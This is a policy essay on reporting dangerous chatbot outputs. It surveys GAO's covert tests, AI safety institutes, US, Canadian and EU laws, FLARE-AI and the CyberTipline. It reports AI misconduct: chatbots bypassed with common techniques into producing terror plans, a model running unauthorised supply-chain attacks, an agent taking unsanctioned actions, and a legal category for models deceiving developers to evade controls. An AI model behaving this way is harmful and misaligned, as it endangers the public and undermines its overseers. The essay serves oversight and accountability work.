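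Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, expects police to be overwhelmed by reports. He told the Times that they can do little with reports that aren't "timely, relevant and actionable". The experience with banks supports his concern. The US Treasury bureau that collects banks' suspicious-activity reports received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks report a great deal because they risk a penalty for failing to report, but usually not for reporting too much. Chatbot companies would have the same incentive and much stranger material, including novels, role-play, and researchers' invented plots. Marple accepts that there would be false positives, but thinks a long conversation is easier to judge than a search for a few words.

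German's objection is stronger against an unlimited duty to report than against a narrow one. Police can handle two referrals a day from OpenAI, but not a report on every user who mentions a gun. The threshold for reporting therefore matters more than whether reporting is compulsory, and each company now sets its own. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a single national threshold. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, instead wants companies to disclose more about how they handle such cases.

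Canada's proposed Digital Safety Act, Bill C-34, combines parts of both ideas. The bill, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would require a new commission to issue guidelines on when a chatbot company "should notify" the RCMP that someone may be about to kill or seriously injure another person. Companies would not have to search for such cases. They would have to tell the commission what criteria they use, how many times they notified the police, and in what circumstances. They would also have to publish a version of this information that leaves out the circumstances. These reports would supply some of the figures missing from OpenAI's 200 referrals.

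The bill would also let anyone in Canada write to the commission, without going through the police, about harmful content from a regulated chatbot or about a chatbot that encourages suicide or violence. Companies would have to make their chatbots interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill themselves or somebody else, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This is easier for a small provider than a threat assessment, and it doesn't require staff to be on duty.

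However, a chatbot falls under the bill only if it has a "significant number of users", a threshold the government would set by regulation, or if the government designates it individually because it poses a significant risk of harm. The five-person companion app would probably have too few users to qualify automatically. A well-documented report of its outputs could persuade the government to designate it, but the bill's formal channel for such reports opens only after designation.

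Civil liberties groups expect the guidelines to work like orders. An article in the Epoch Times, *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue will make companies overcautious. The government's own legal assessment, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop telling it about thoughts of violence or suicide, so it never offers them a crisis line. That is a good reason to require reports only for serious threats against other people, and to let the chatbot respond to despair by offering help.

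American prosecutors are so far asking for voluntary changes. On December 3, 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent AI companies letters signed by 21 prosecutors, including all five New York City district attorneys. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they want chatbots to withhold information on illegally modifying guns, buying them without a background check or building untraceable ones. If a user shows both an interest in guns and violent or suicidal intent, they want the chatbot to enter a crisis mode that the user can't talk it out of. They also want people to review the riskiest conversations and refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams.

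The prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting police about users who plan to harm others. OpenAI promised in an April post to notify police of imminent and credible risks, but the company decides what qualifies and can change the rule at any time. The prosecutors can bring criminal charges, but they asked for meetings in their letters, which suggests they don't see an obvious charge to bring.

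Most of their requests concern what chatbots tell people, which makes them a kind of output report, though about guns rather than bombs or poisons. The letters went to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snap, X and Character.AI. ABC News lists no recipient as small as Nomi or Chub AI. But a local prosecutor who has signed such a letter has already taken an interest in dangerous answers, so they would be a sensible person to send the screenshots to if the companion app also explains how to build an untraceable gun.

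## AI safety institutes and frontier laws: expertise aimed at the largest developers

Police and prosecutors mostly learn what a chatbot will explain after someone has used the information. In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies that made them. The investigators got each chatbot to help plan terrorist attacks, and each produced a plan that GAO judged workable.

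GAO had experts check the plans, which no user with screenshots could do. But it tested only the four most-used chatbots, and the other public bodies with such expertise also focus mostly on the largest developers.

### GAO's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people might misuse commercial AI to threaten national security or damage the economy. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators worked with experts to choose two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. They ran the experiment once per chatbot, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

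GAO investigators got an attack plan from each of four chatbots in less than 12 hours. All four plans included a method and specific targets, and three suggested when to attack. Each chatbot refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. One company locked GAO's account only after its chatbot had produced the plan, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

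GAO checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews, including one with the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. The experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The plans also contained mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place (Mascaro, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026). GAO acknowledges that none of the information was new, but argues that the chatbots turned it into plans in hours rather than weeks or months.

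The companies' best objection is that GAO had no control group, so it couldn't show whether a search engine would have provided the same material. This is a fair criticism of any claim about how much time the chatbots saved, but it doesn't affect the finding that the safeguards failed. SpaceXAI also noted that GAO used a paid American account, which it said carries a "lower risk profile" and has different moderation rules. A terrorist could also buy a subscription, although the payment might help police trace them.

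One company reviewed the responses to more than 300 of GAO's prompts and classed about a third as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, replied that his team had still got what it was after. Refusing a third of the time doesn't help much against someone willing to ask 300 times. It helps more with a teenager who asks once out of curiosity, but a companion app that answers the first plain question lacks even that protection.

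ABC News reports that GAO interviewed officials from the four companies and shared its findings with them on request. Anthropic still said it could not verify the findings. Nomi had made a similar complaint when The Conversation withheld Ciriello's transcript, so a government agency with secure ways to send evidence seems to have had the same problem as a news site.

GAO sent its report to Hassan on October 16 and released it publicly on November 18, at least five months after the tests. By then, all four companies could say that they had improved their products. The report ends with concluding observations and has no recommendations section. GAO normally examines what federal agencies do and tells them what to change, but this report examined four private products.

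Hassan is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and plans to hold a hearing on AI risks early that year. She wants to block the release of models that lack adequate safeguards and require companies to report illegal activity to the police. She can propose these measures to Congress, but neither she nor GAO can order a company to fix a chatbot.

A user of the five-person companion app can't commission a test like this, because GAO takes its assignments from Congress. They could write to their senator, whose staff might send the company a letter.

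### Two institutes with experts and no powers

Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI models for safety problems all year round. The government set it up in late 2023, and it has about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They include weapons inspectors and public health researchers. The institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested and got AI systems to share instructions for chemical and biological weapons.

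The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, so its total headcount is probably higher. Its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. It has reported funding of about £66 million a year. It has a separate team for chemical and biological risks, which was hiring a specialist in biological models in the summer of 2026 (AI Security Institute, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*). If a chatbot gives someone what looks like a recipe for nerve gas, the institute's specialists could probably tell whether it would work. Some police specialists could too, but few of them also know how the model produced it.

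The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The administration told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign models as well as American ones. It started out much smaller than the British institute, with a budget of up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. It can draw on experts elsewhere in the US government, including those at the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons.

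Neither institute can fine a developer or order it to change a model, and both need developers' permission to test unreleased models. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Developers who agree get free testing from people with security clearances, which they can mention when politicians ask about safety. The institutes have probably never contacted an unnamed company that offers a companion app.

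### A one-day repair and an evaluation nobody had to answer

The voluntary system can work quickly. In September 2025 OpenAI described how CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can use a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that, combined with a way of hijacking the agent, could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

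The British institute tested the same product's safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and used others to retrain its classifiers. It had given the testers access that ordinary users don't get, including versions of its models with some safeguards removed. Someone at OpenAI was expecting the reports and knew how to read them, whereas a person who writes to a small app's support address gets neither special access nor a reader prepared for the report.

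CAISI needed no permission for its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published that same month, because DeepSeek releases open-weight models, which CAISI could download. CAISI found that R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards. The American models CAISI chose for comparison complied with 8 percent.

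DeepSeek had no agreement with CAISI and no duty to respond. Even if it had wanted to help, it couldn't have repaired the copies that other companies were already running. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, and the US government, which promotes American AI, chose the American models for the comparison. Still, the difference between 94 and 8 percent is too large to be explained by that choice.

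A small provider choosing an open-weight model could have learned from these figures that the model would refuse very little once a user pushed, and that the provider would need its own filter. Publishing such evaluations may be the most useful thing a safety institute can do for small apps at present, but it only helps if someone at a five-person company reads them.

### Sending an institute a report

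Neither institute appears to have a channel for the public to report dangerous answers, and neither seems to have published a case in which it acted on a report about a small app. They may have done so without publishing it, since they keep much of their work secret. The AI Security Institute says it can't publish its full methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive. It invites potential collaborators to get in touch, but that invitation is mainly for researchers.

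The companion app also fits badly with the AI Security Institute's priorities. The institute prioritizes risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and risks that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse. A chatbot that explains an ordinary explosive, using a model a year or two old, probably fits neither description. But the institute's remit includes criminal misuse, so such a report wouldn't be completely out of place.

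The AI Security Institute's recent publications cover very different problems from dangerous outputs in small apps. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) without authorisation in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also reported an incident in which an AI agent took unsanctioned actions during the institute's own cyber testing. With this work to do, its hundred specialists can't also review screenshots from every companion app.

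An institute is worth writing to if the answer concerns a chemical or biological weapon and the reporter has some idea which model produced it. The institute could assess the answer and, if the model came from a cooperating developer, pass the finding to someone who would read it. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK institute already helps companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are released. The first message should describe the problem, leave out the dangerous instructions, and ask how to send them safely.

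### The incident laws

Several new laws require AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for reports from the public, but the law's definitions exclude almost everything the user with the screenshots might want to report.

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips lower the cost, but a seven-person company is still unlikely to cross the threshold unintentionally. The law's heavier duties, such as publishing a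 plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Frontier developers of any size must report, but only large ones risk a penalty for failing to do so, of up to $1 million per violation.

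Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- someone gaining access to a model's files or altering or stealing them without permission, with death or injury as a result
- loss of control over a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

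A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things. The relevant one here is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Ordinary explosives aren't on the list. The law also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form without an AI model.

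So the companion app's bomb instructions fall outside SB 53 for several reasons. The company didn't train a frontier model, the law doesn't cover this kind of weapon, and nobody has used it. GAO's results probably wouldn't qualify either, even though they came from four of the world's best-known AI products. The plans involved conventional bombs, a drone and firearms, GAO found them by testing, and it acknowledges that the information already existed. Legislators may not realize that California's requirement to report serious AI incidents doesn't cover a workable plan for a mass-casualty bombing.

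The public channel has the same limits, since people are supposed to report critical safety incidents and explain why theirs qualifies. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from frontier developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The channel would suit someone who knew that a frontier model had helped with a mass poisoning. For anything less, a user could still send a short account and hope that the office passed it on, though the office has no duty to.

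New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a news site on payments and financial regulation, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and that a first violation can cost them up to $1 million. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. As amended, the act closely follows California's law, and the main difference for incident reports is a shorter deadline. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. It will also require large frontier developers to pay for annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

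The European Union's AI Act has one set of incident rules for the most powerful general-purpose models and another for AI systems that do "high-risk" jobs, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Neither set uses revenue as a threshold. In both cases, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death is enough, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

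A hypothetical example is a company with seven staff that runs a companion app on an open-weight model someone else trained.

| Law | Who has to report | Who receives the report | The seven-person company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt, because it trained no such model |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt on both size and training |
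| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | State authorities | Exempt in the same way |
| EU AI Act, powerful general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Exempt unless it retrains the model very heavily |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems on the Act's high-risk list, whatever their size | The national market surveillance authority, which checks products | Usually exempt, because companionship isn't on the list |

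Fine-tuning could in theory change some of these answers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Chub AI retrained many of its models in-house, but a small company's fine-tuning normally needs a tiny fraction of what the original did. SB 53 also counts later training towards its computing-power total, but is less clear about who becomes responsible when one company fine-tunes another's frontier model. A small provider that counted as a frontier developer would have to report incidents, but would face no penalty under SB 53 for failing to.

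In the EU, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the AI Act can also complain to a market surveillance authority, whether or not there has been an incident. The Act bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, with no exemption for small companies. A complaint about an app that urged a depressed user towards suicide could cite this ban. The case would be difficult because the authority would have to decide whether the app exploited the user's condition or just answered badly. The ban would hardly apply to an app that gave a user a bomb recipe on request.

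### California's companion chatbot law

Two weeks after SB 53, California passed a very different law, SB 243, which has also been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state, regardless of revenue, number of users or computing power. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Customer service bots and most video game characters are exempt. The law would seem to cover Nomi, Replika and the five-person app.

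The company may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses such thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. The company must publish the protocol's details on its website. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. From July 2027, it will have to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times it referred users to a crisis service.

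Most of this protects adults as well as children. It would cover a Californian in Nowatzki's position, while Australia's present codes probably wouldn't. The law now requires something close to the crisis line he asked Nomi to add. When eSafety questioned Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, they weren't referring users in crisis to help. A company that failed to do so in California would now be breaking the law.

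The publication rule makes reporting unusually easy, because a person can check the company's website in a few minutes to see whether it has published a suicide protocol. They don't have to ask the chatbot about suicide again, risk breaking its terms, or send anyone a set of instructions. A missing page doesn't prove that the company has no safeguards, but it is itself a breach, and an official can easily confirm it.

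The law relies on private lawsuits. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Nowatzki was not harmed, so he would probably have had no case. He could have complained to California's attorney general, who can use the state's general unfair competition law against businesses that break other laws. New York's attorney general enforces a similar law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025 and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A complaint about suicide instructions from a small app is therefore more promising there than at the office that will receive frontier incidents.

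Neither companion law deals with weapons. A company could publish an excellent suicide protocol, follow it, and leave its bomb instructions in place.

### Whether size is the right test

The thresholds in the frontier laws have a reasonable purpose. Only strong models are likely to help an amateur through the hard parts of making a biological weapon, and a mistake there could kill thousands. Few specialists can judge such help, so it makes sense for them to start with the developers of the most capable new models. But those developers are not always the most careful. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests, as Engadget reported, Meta AI was among the two least safe of ten chatbots. It also reaches many more people than Nomi does.

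Cost is the other argument. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) notes that safeguards need continuous development and significant resources. A seven-person company could not pay for the yearly audit that Illinois requires, and a law requiring one would probably close the company or drive it out of the state. Large developers could comply and might pick up its customers.

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, so he wasn't simply contradicting himself, but his objection applies to SB 53 too.

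Small companies can also offer a strong model without training one. The British institute estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 that open-weight models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. By winter, a companion app may therefore run an open-weight model as capable as the best closed model from that spring, but without the filters or staff of the closed model's supplier.

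When a small app is built on a frontier model, California's SB 53 makes the model's developer responsible for reporting incidents. But the user's complaint goes to the app's provider, and the law doesn't require the provider to pass it on. If the model is open-weight and its developer is in another country, the developer may never see the conversation, and the state would have trouble making it report anything.

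A lighter duty for small providers would deal with much of this. The law could require them to keep a working address for safety reports, answer within a few days, and forward any report about weapons to their model's supplier, if they have one. They could do this without hiring a chemist or an auditor. SB 243 already makes companies of every size write and publish a protocol for handling suicide-related content, and a legislature could extend that requirement to weapons. A few companies would rather block Californians than comply, as Chub AI blocked Australians, but California has around 39 million people and many of these companies have their offices there.

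Hassan's proposals may or may not cover the companion app. A rule against releasing models without adequate safeguards would bind the companies that train them. It would apply to the app only if Congress also defined "release" to include five people offering the public a new character that runs on someone else's model.

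## Shared reporting systems: FLARE-AI and the CyberTipline

A user who wanted to report the companion app's bomb instructions to everyone who might intervene would have to write separately to the app company, its model supplier, two app stores and at least one regulator. A clearing house would take a single report and pass it to all of them. The CyberTipline has been the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material since 1998, and it now receives more than 21 million reports a year. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build something similar for AI flaws.

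### Twelve systems that don't connect

Before they built FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI problems. Four belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each accepts reports only about its owner's products. The other eight, run by security organisations, incident databases and other bodies, cover any AI system. Many of the AI researchers consulted had never heard of most of these eight, and a user with screenshots probably hasn't either.

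The shortest form among the 12 systems has 7 fields and the longest has 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and eight coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report. OpenAI's form for ordinary users to report objectionable content offers neither anonymity nor coordination with other organisations. Programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws often exclude content problems, so they may reject a report about a bomb recipe.

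Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted more detail. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The nine experts from AI developers worked for companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. None came from a small provider, so no one consulted could say how a five-person company would handle a report.

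### Filling in the form

FLARE-AI users first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which of four kinds of report they write. The companion app's bomb instructions would presumably go in a vulnerability report, because nobody has used them but an attacker could. Suicide instructions mainly endanger the person who asked, so they would probably go in a hazard report, which may suit different recipients.

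The user then names the system, chooses the type of harm and describes what happened. Only six fields are compulsory, but the user can fill in up to 30. The form displays the product's policies, which helps the user find the rule that the answer broke. It also lets the user enter "unknown" for the AI system, which is useful because few small apps reveal which model they use.

Finally, the form produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients. The user can change the recipients, or download the file and send it themselves. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which protects reporters but also means that nobody there will notice if a company never replies. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports and route them to everyone affected along the supply chain. So far, FLARE-AI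 provides the form and some of the routing, but no staffed centre.

### When the app company isn't on the list

Longpre and colleagues developed the system with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and several coordinators and databases. They write that several of these have committed to connecting to it. But at launch, Zhu and colleagues described delivery as "not fully active". One confirmed connection is to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

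The companion app's five-person team has made no such commitment. If the user knows which model the app runs on, the report may reach the model's developer, which can act on it if the developer also serves the model. Otherwise, the report can go only to coordinators and databases. The user could still email the finished file to the app's support address, though their first message there has gone unanswered for two weeks.

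Most small apps rely on another company's model. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through such reliance, or through fine-tuned models, to future work. They also acknowledge that smaller developers may find it harder to adopt machine-readable reports.

FLARE-AI has no published count of the reports it has delivered or the flaws it has helped to fix, so it is too early to call it a working clearing house. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) gives a bomb-making recipe as an example of what people could report, so the companion app is at least the kind of case FLARE-AI was built for. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that such schemes must manage a flood of reports, many of them minor, and need credible and authoritative organisations behind them.

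A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 could provide some of that authority. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, to set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. But the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the programme as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. A developer that ignores its customers' emails is unlikely to take part in a voluntary programme.

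### Recording a problem and getting it fixed

CERT/CC comes closest to getting a flaw fixed, among the recipients that accept reports about any company's AI. Its experts review each FLARE-AI report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built the flawed technology into their products. They can also give the flaw a public identification number and publish a note about it. This would be very useful if the same weakness appeared in dozens of companion apps.

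CERT/CC can't order anyone to repair anything, and it usually handles security vulnerabilities, such as a flaw that lets someone break into a system and steal data. A user doesn't have to break into an app that explains explosives when asked a plain question, so CERT/CC might decide that the report belongs elsewhere, or it might treat the missing safeguard as a vulnerability.

The AI Incident Database collects cases that have appeared in the news so people can study trends. It has separate entries for the tests in which Nomi explained bomb-making and suicide and for McCarthy's conversation about killing his father. The database is one of the four systems in the survey that don't coordinate with other organisations. An entry can still help someone who writes to a regulator, because it shows that a problem was public and had happened more than once. It could also be evidence of what the provider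 ought to have known under Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated system. Its monitor scans 150,000 news sources and uses AI to detect and sort incidents, according to the OECD. A complaint that never reaches the press therefore won't appear in it. The OECD has been developing a way for people to submit cases, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

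Automation can also introduce mistakes. The monitor's entry on Nomi, *AI Chatbot Nomi Sparks Harmful Incitement* (2025), describes the harms, including injury to people, as "realized and documented". But the people known to have tested Nomi came to no harm. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views. Anyone reporting an app should check the original article before citing such an entry, because an official who finds one exaggeration may doubt the rest of the report.

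### Deadlines and publication

Security researchers can put pressure on companies that would rather ignore them through coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the company about a flaw privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the finding. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure greatly speeds up repairs.

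The method can work for AI too. Researchers found that one of OpenAI's models, when asked to repeat certain words a thousand times, began to output personal information from its training data. They worked with OpenAI to make sure the flaw was fixed before making it public, WIRED reports.

Publishing a software flaw may help attackers for a while, but it also tells users to install the fix or stop using the product. Publishing a chatbot's bomb-making instructions gives potential victims no similar way to protect themselves, and the instructions remain just as dangerous after the company fixes the chatbot. Publishing the question that produced them can also do harm because, as Stanford CRFM points out, a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones. The same question might work on other apps whose makers have had no warning.

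A deadline can still work if the reporter publishes only the app's name, the general subject of the answer and the dates of the warnings the company ignored. These details are enough to embarrass the company and to let parents decide whether their children should use the app.

Naming the app tells a would-be bomber where to ask. For an ordinary explosive, that risk seems worth taking once the company has ignored repeated warnings, since similar information usually exists elsewhere. For a chemical or biological weapon, it would be better to keep the name private until somebody has stopped the app from giving those answers, even if the deadline passes. The reporter should meanwhile look for a supplier, host or official who can act.

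It is also hard to tell when a company has met the deadline. Longpre and colleagues note that machine-learning models have no clear line between vulnerable and safe states. Suppose the app used to explain how to make bombs every time and now does so in one attempt out of twenty. Someone who asks ten times has about a 60 percent chance of seeing only refusals, and could wrongly conclude that the company has fixed the problem. Asking the company what it changed can help, because a new filter on answers about explosives is better evidence of a fix than a few refusals.

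### How the CyberTipline works

The CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), depends on American companies' legal duty to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. A 2024 law extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. NCMEC tries to work out where the offence happened and sends the report to the police there. It has police partners in 170 countries and territories.

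NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year, of which only about 170,000 came from the public. Just over 300 companies sent the rest, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters. NCMEC identified more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC at first reported 1.5 million for 2025, but about 1.1 million of those came from Amazon's AI services, which had detected possible abuse material in training data and supplied nothing that could identify an offender or a victim. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives a 2025 total of more than 400,000. About half of these don't contain enough information to show how anyone used the AI.

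Police have the same difficulty with many other reports. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, based on interviews with 66 people, found that officers were overwhelmed by the volume of reports and could not tell which to investigate first. For example, two reports might each describe someone uploading a single illegal image, with nothing to show that only one of them would lead police to a child the uploader is abusing.

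Some companies leave basic details out of their reports, such as the internet address the user uploaded the file from. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024), in *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, add that small platforms may not know what police need. Police also receive repeated reports of the same illegal memes, which people shared as a bad joke. Companies can mark these as memes on the form, but many don't, so officers have to close the reports one by one.

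Between 5 and 7.6 percent of American reports lead to an arrest, according to estimates in Techdirt. About two thirds of the country's specialist child-abuse units at one point refused Meta's tips because the tips were so poor, according to testimony reported by MLex, a legal news service. Even so, the people Grossman and colleagues interviewed were glad the CyberTipline exists, because it leads police to abused children.

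The total number of reports is a poor guide to danger. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that growth in reports over the previous decade largely followed growth in social media accounts. A clearing house for chatbots would likewise receive the most reports about the most popular products, and perhaps only one about an obscure app that answers every question about explosives.

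### What would carry over to weapons instructions

| Feature of the CyberTipline | Would it work for weapons instructions? |
|---|---|
| A single place to report any company | Yes |
| Staff who label material so that others can prioritise it | Yes, if they include weapons specialists |
| Repeated notices until a company responds | Yes, but staff would have to test the chatbot again |
| A duty on companies to keep the evidence | Yes |
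| A duty on companies to report what they become aware of | Only with a precise definition of what to report |
| Digital fingerprints that recognise known files | Rarely, because a chatbot can word each answer differently |
| Referral to the police where the user lives | Only if the user may be planning harm |

The last three features depend heavily on the material itself being illegal. A moderator who recognises a picture of child abuse doesn't need to know why the user has it. Whether a bomb recipe is illegal, at least under American law, depends partly on who sent it to whom and why, and a company's staff can't tell that from the text alone.

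A duty to report weapons instructions would therefore need its own definition, such as working instructions for making any weapon on a short list. Companies would also need someone to ask in doubtful cases. Otherwise they would probably over-report, as banks do, and specialists would spend time reviewing students' chemistry questions, as police now do with memes.

The digital fingerprints work because people share the same abuse files repeatedly. Only 48 percent of the images and 28 percent of the videos that companies sent NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Chatbots' answers don't repeat in this way.

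NCMEC's practice of following up would be easier for FLARE-AI to copy, and it is what FLARE-AI most needs. In 2025, NCMEC sent online companies more than 172,000 notices about explicit or exploitative material involving children. It tracks each case and keeps sending notices until the company deals with it. Companies removed images and videos in an average of 2.6 days. FLARE-AI would probably achieve more by having a staff member write to the companion app's company every week, and tell its model supplier and app stores if nobody answered, than by improving its reporting form.

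NCMEC also pressures companies that send poor reports. It publicly named 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence took place, including Amazon AI Services, xAI and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. Amazon and xAI had already improved by the time the list came out, so NCMEC's private warnings probably helped more than the publicity. A small provider that had never received a report might also respond to a private warning.

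A clearing house for dangerous outputs could publish exact instructions for collecting evidence that a product explains bomb-making, because that evidence isn't usually needed to convict a user. NCMEC has less freedom to give such guidance. An American appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC is a government entity or agent, so prosecutors could lose evidence if it told companies what to look for. It therefore hesitates even to put its advice on good reports in writing. Zadig fears that prosecutors would also lose evidence under a duty to report threats, and a clearing house would have to handle threat reports separately.

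### What to put in a report

The CyberTipline's problems suggest that a few precise details help more than a long complaint. The table combines what recipients asked for in the FLARE-AI consultation with what the companion app's user could realistically provide.

| Detail | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|
| App, company, version, and whether it was the phone app or the website | To test the same product |
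| The model, if known, and how the reporter knows | To find the supplier |
| Country | To work out which law applies |
| Date, time, time zone, and any conversation link or number | To find the conversation in the company's records |
| The subject of the answer and, in general terms, how detailed it was | To decide how urgent the report is |
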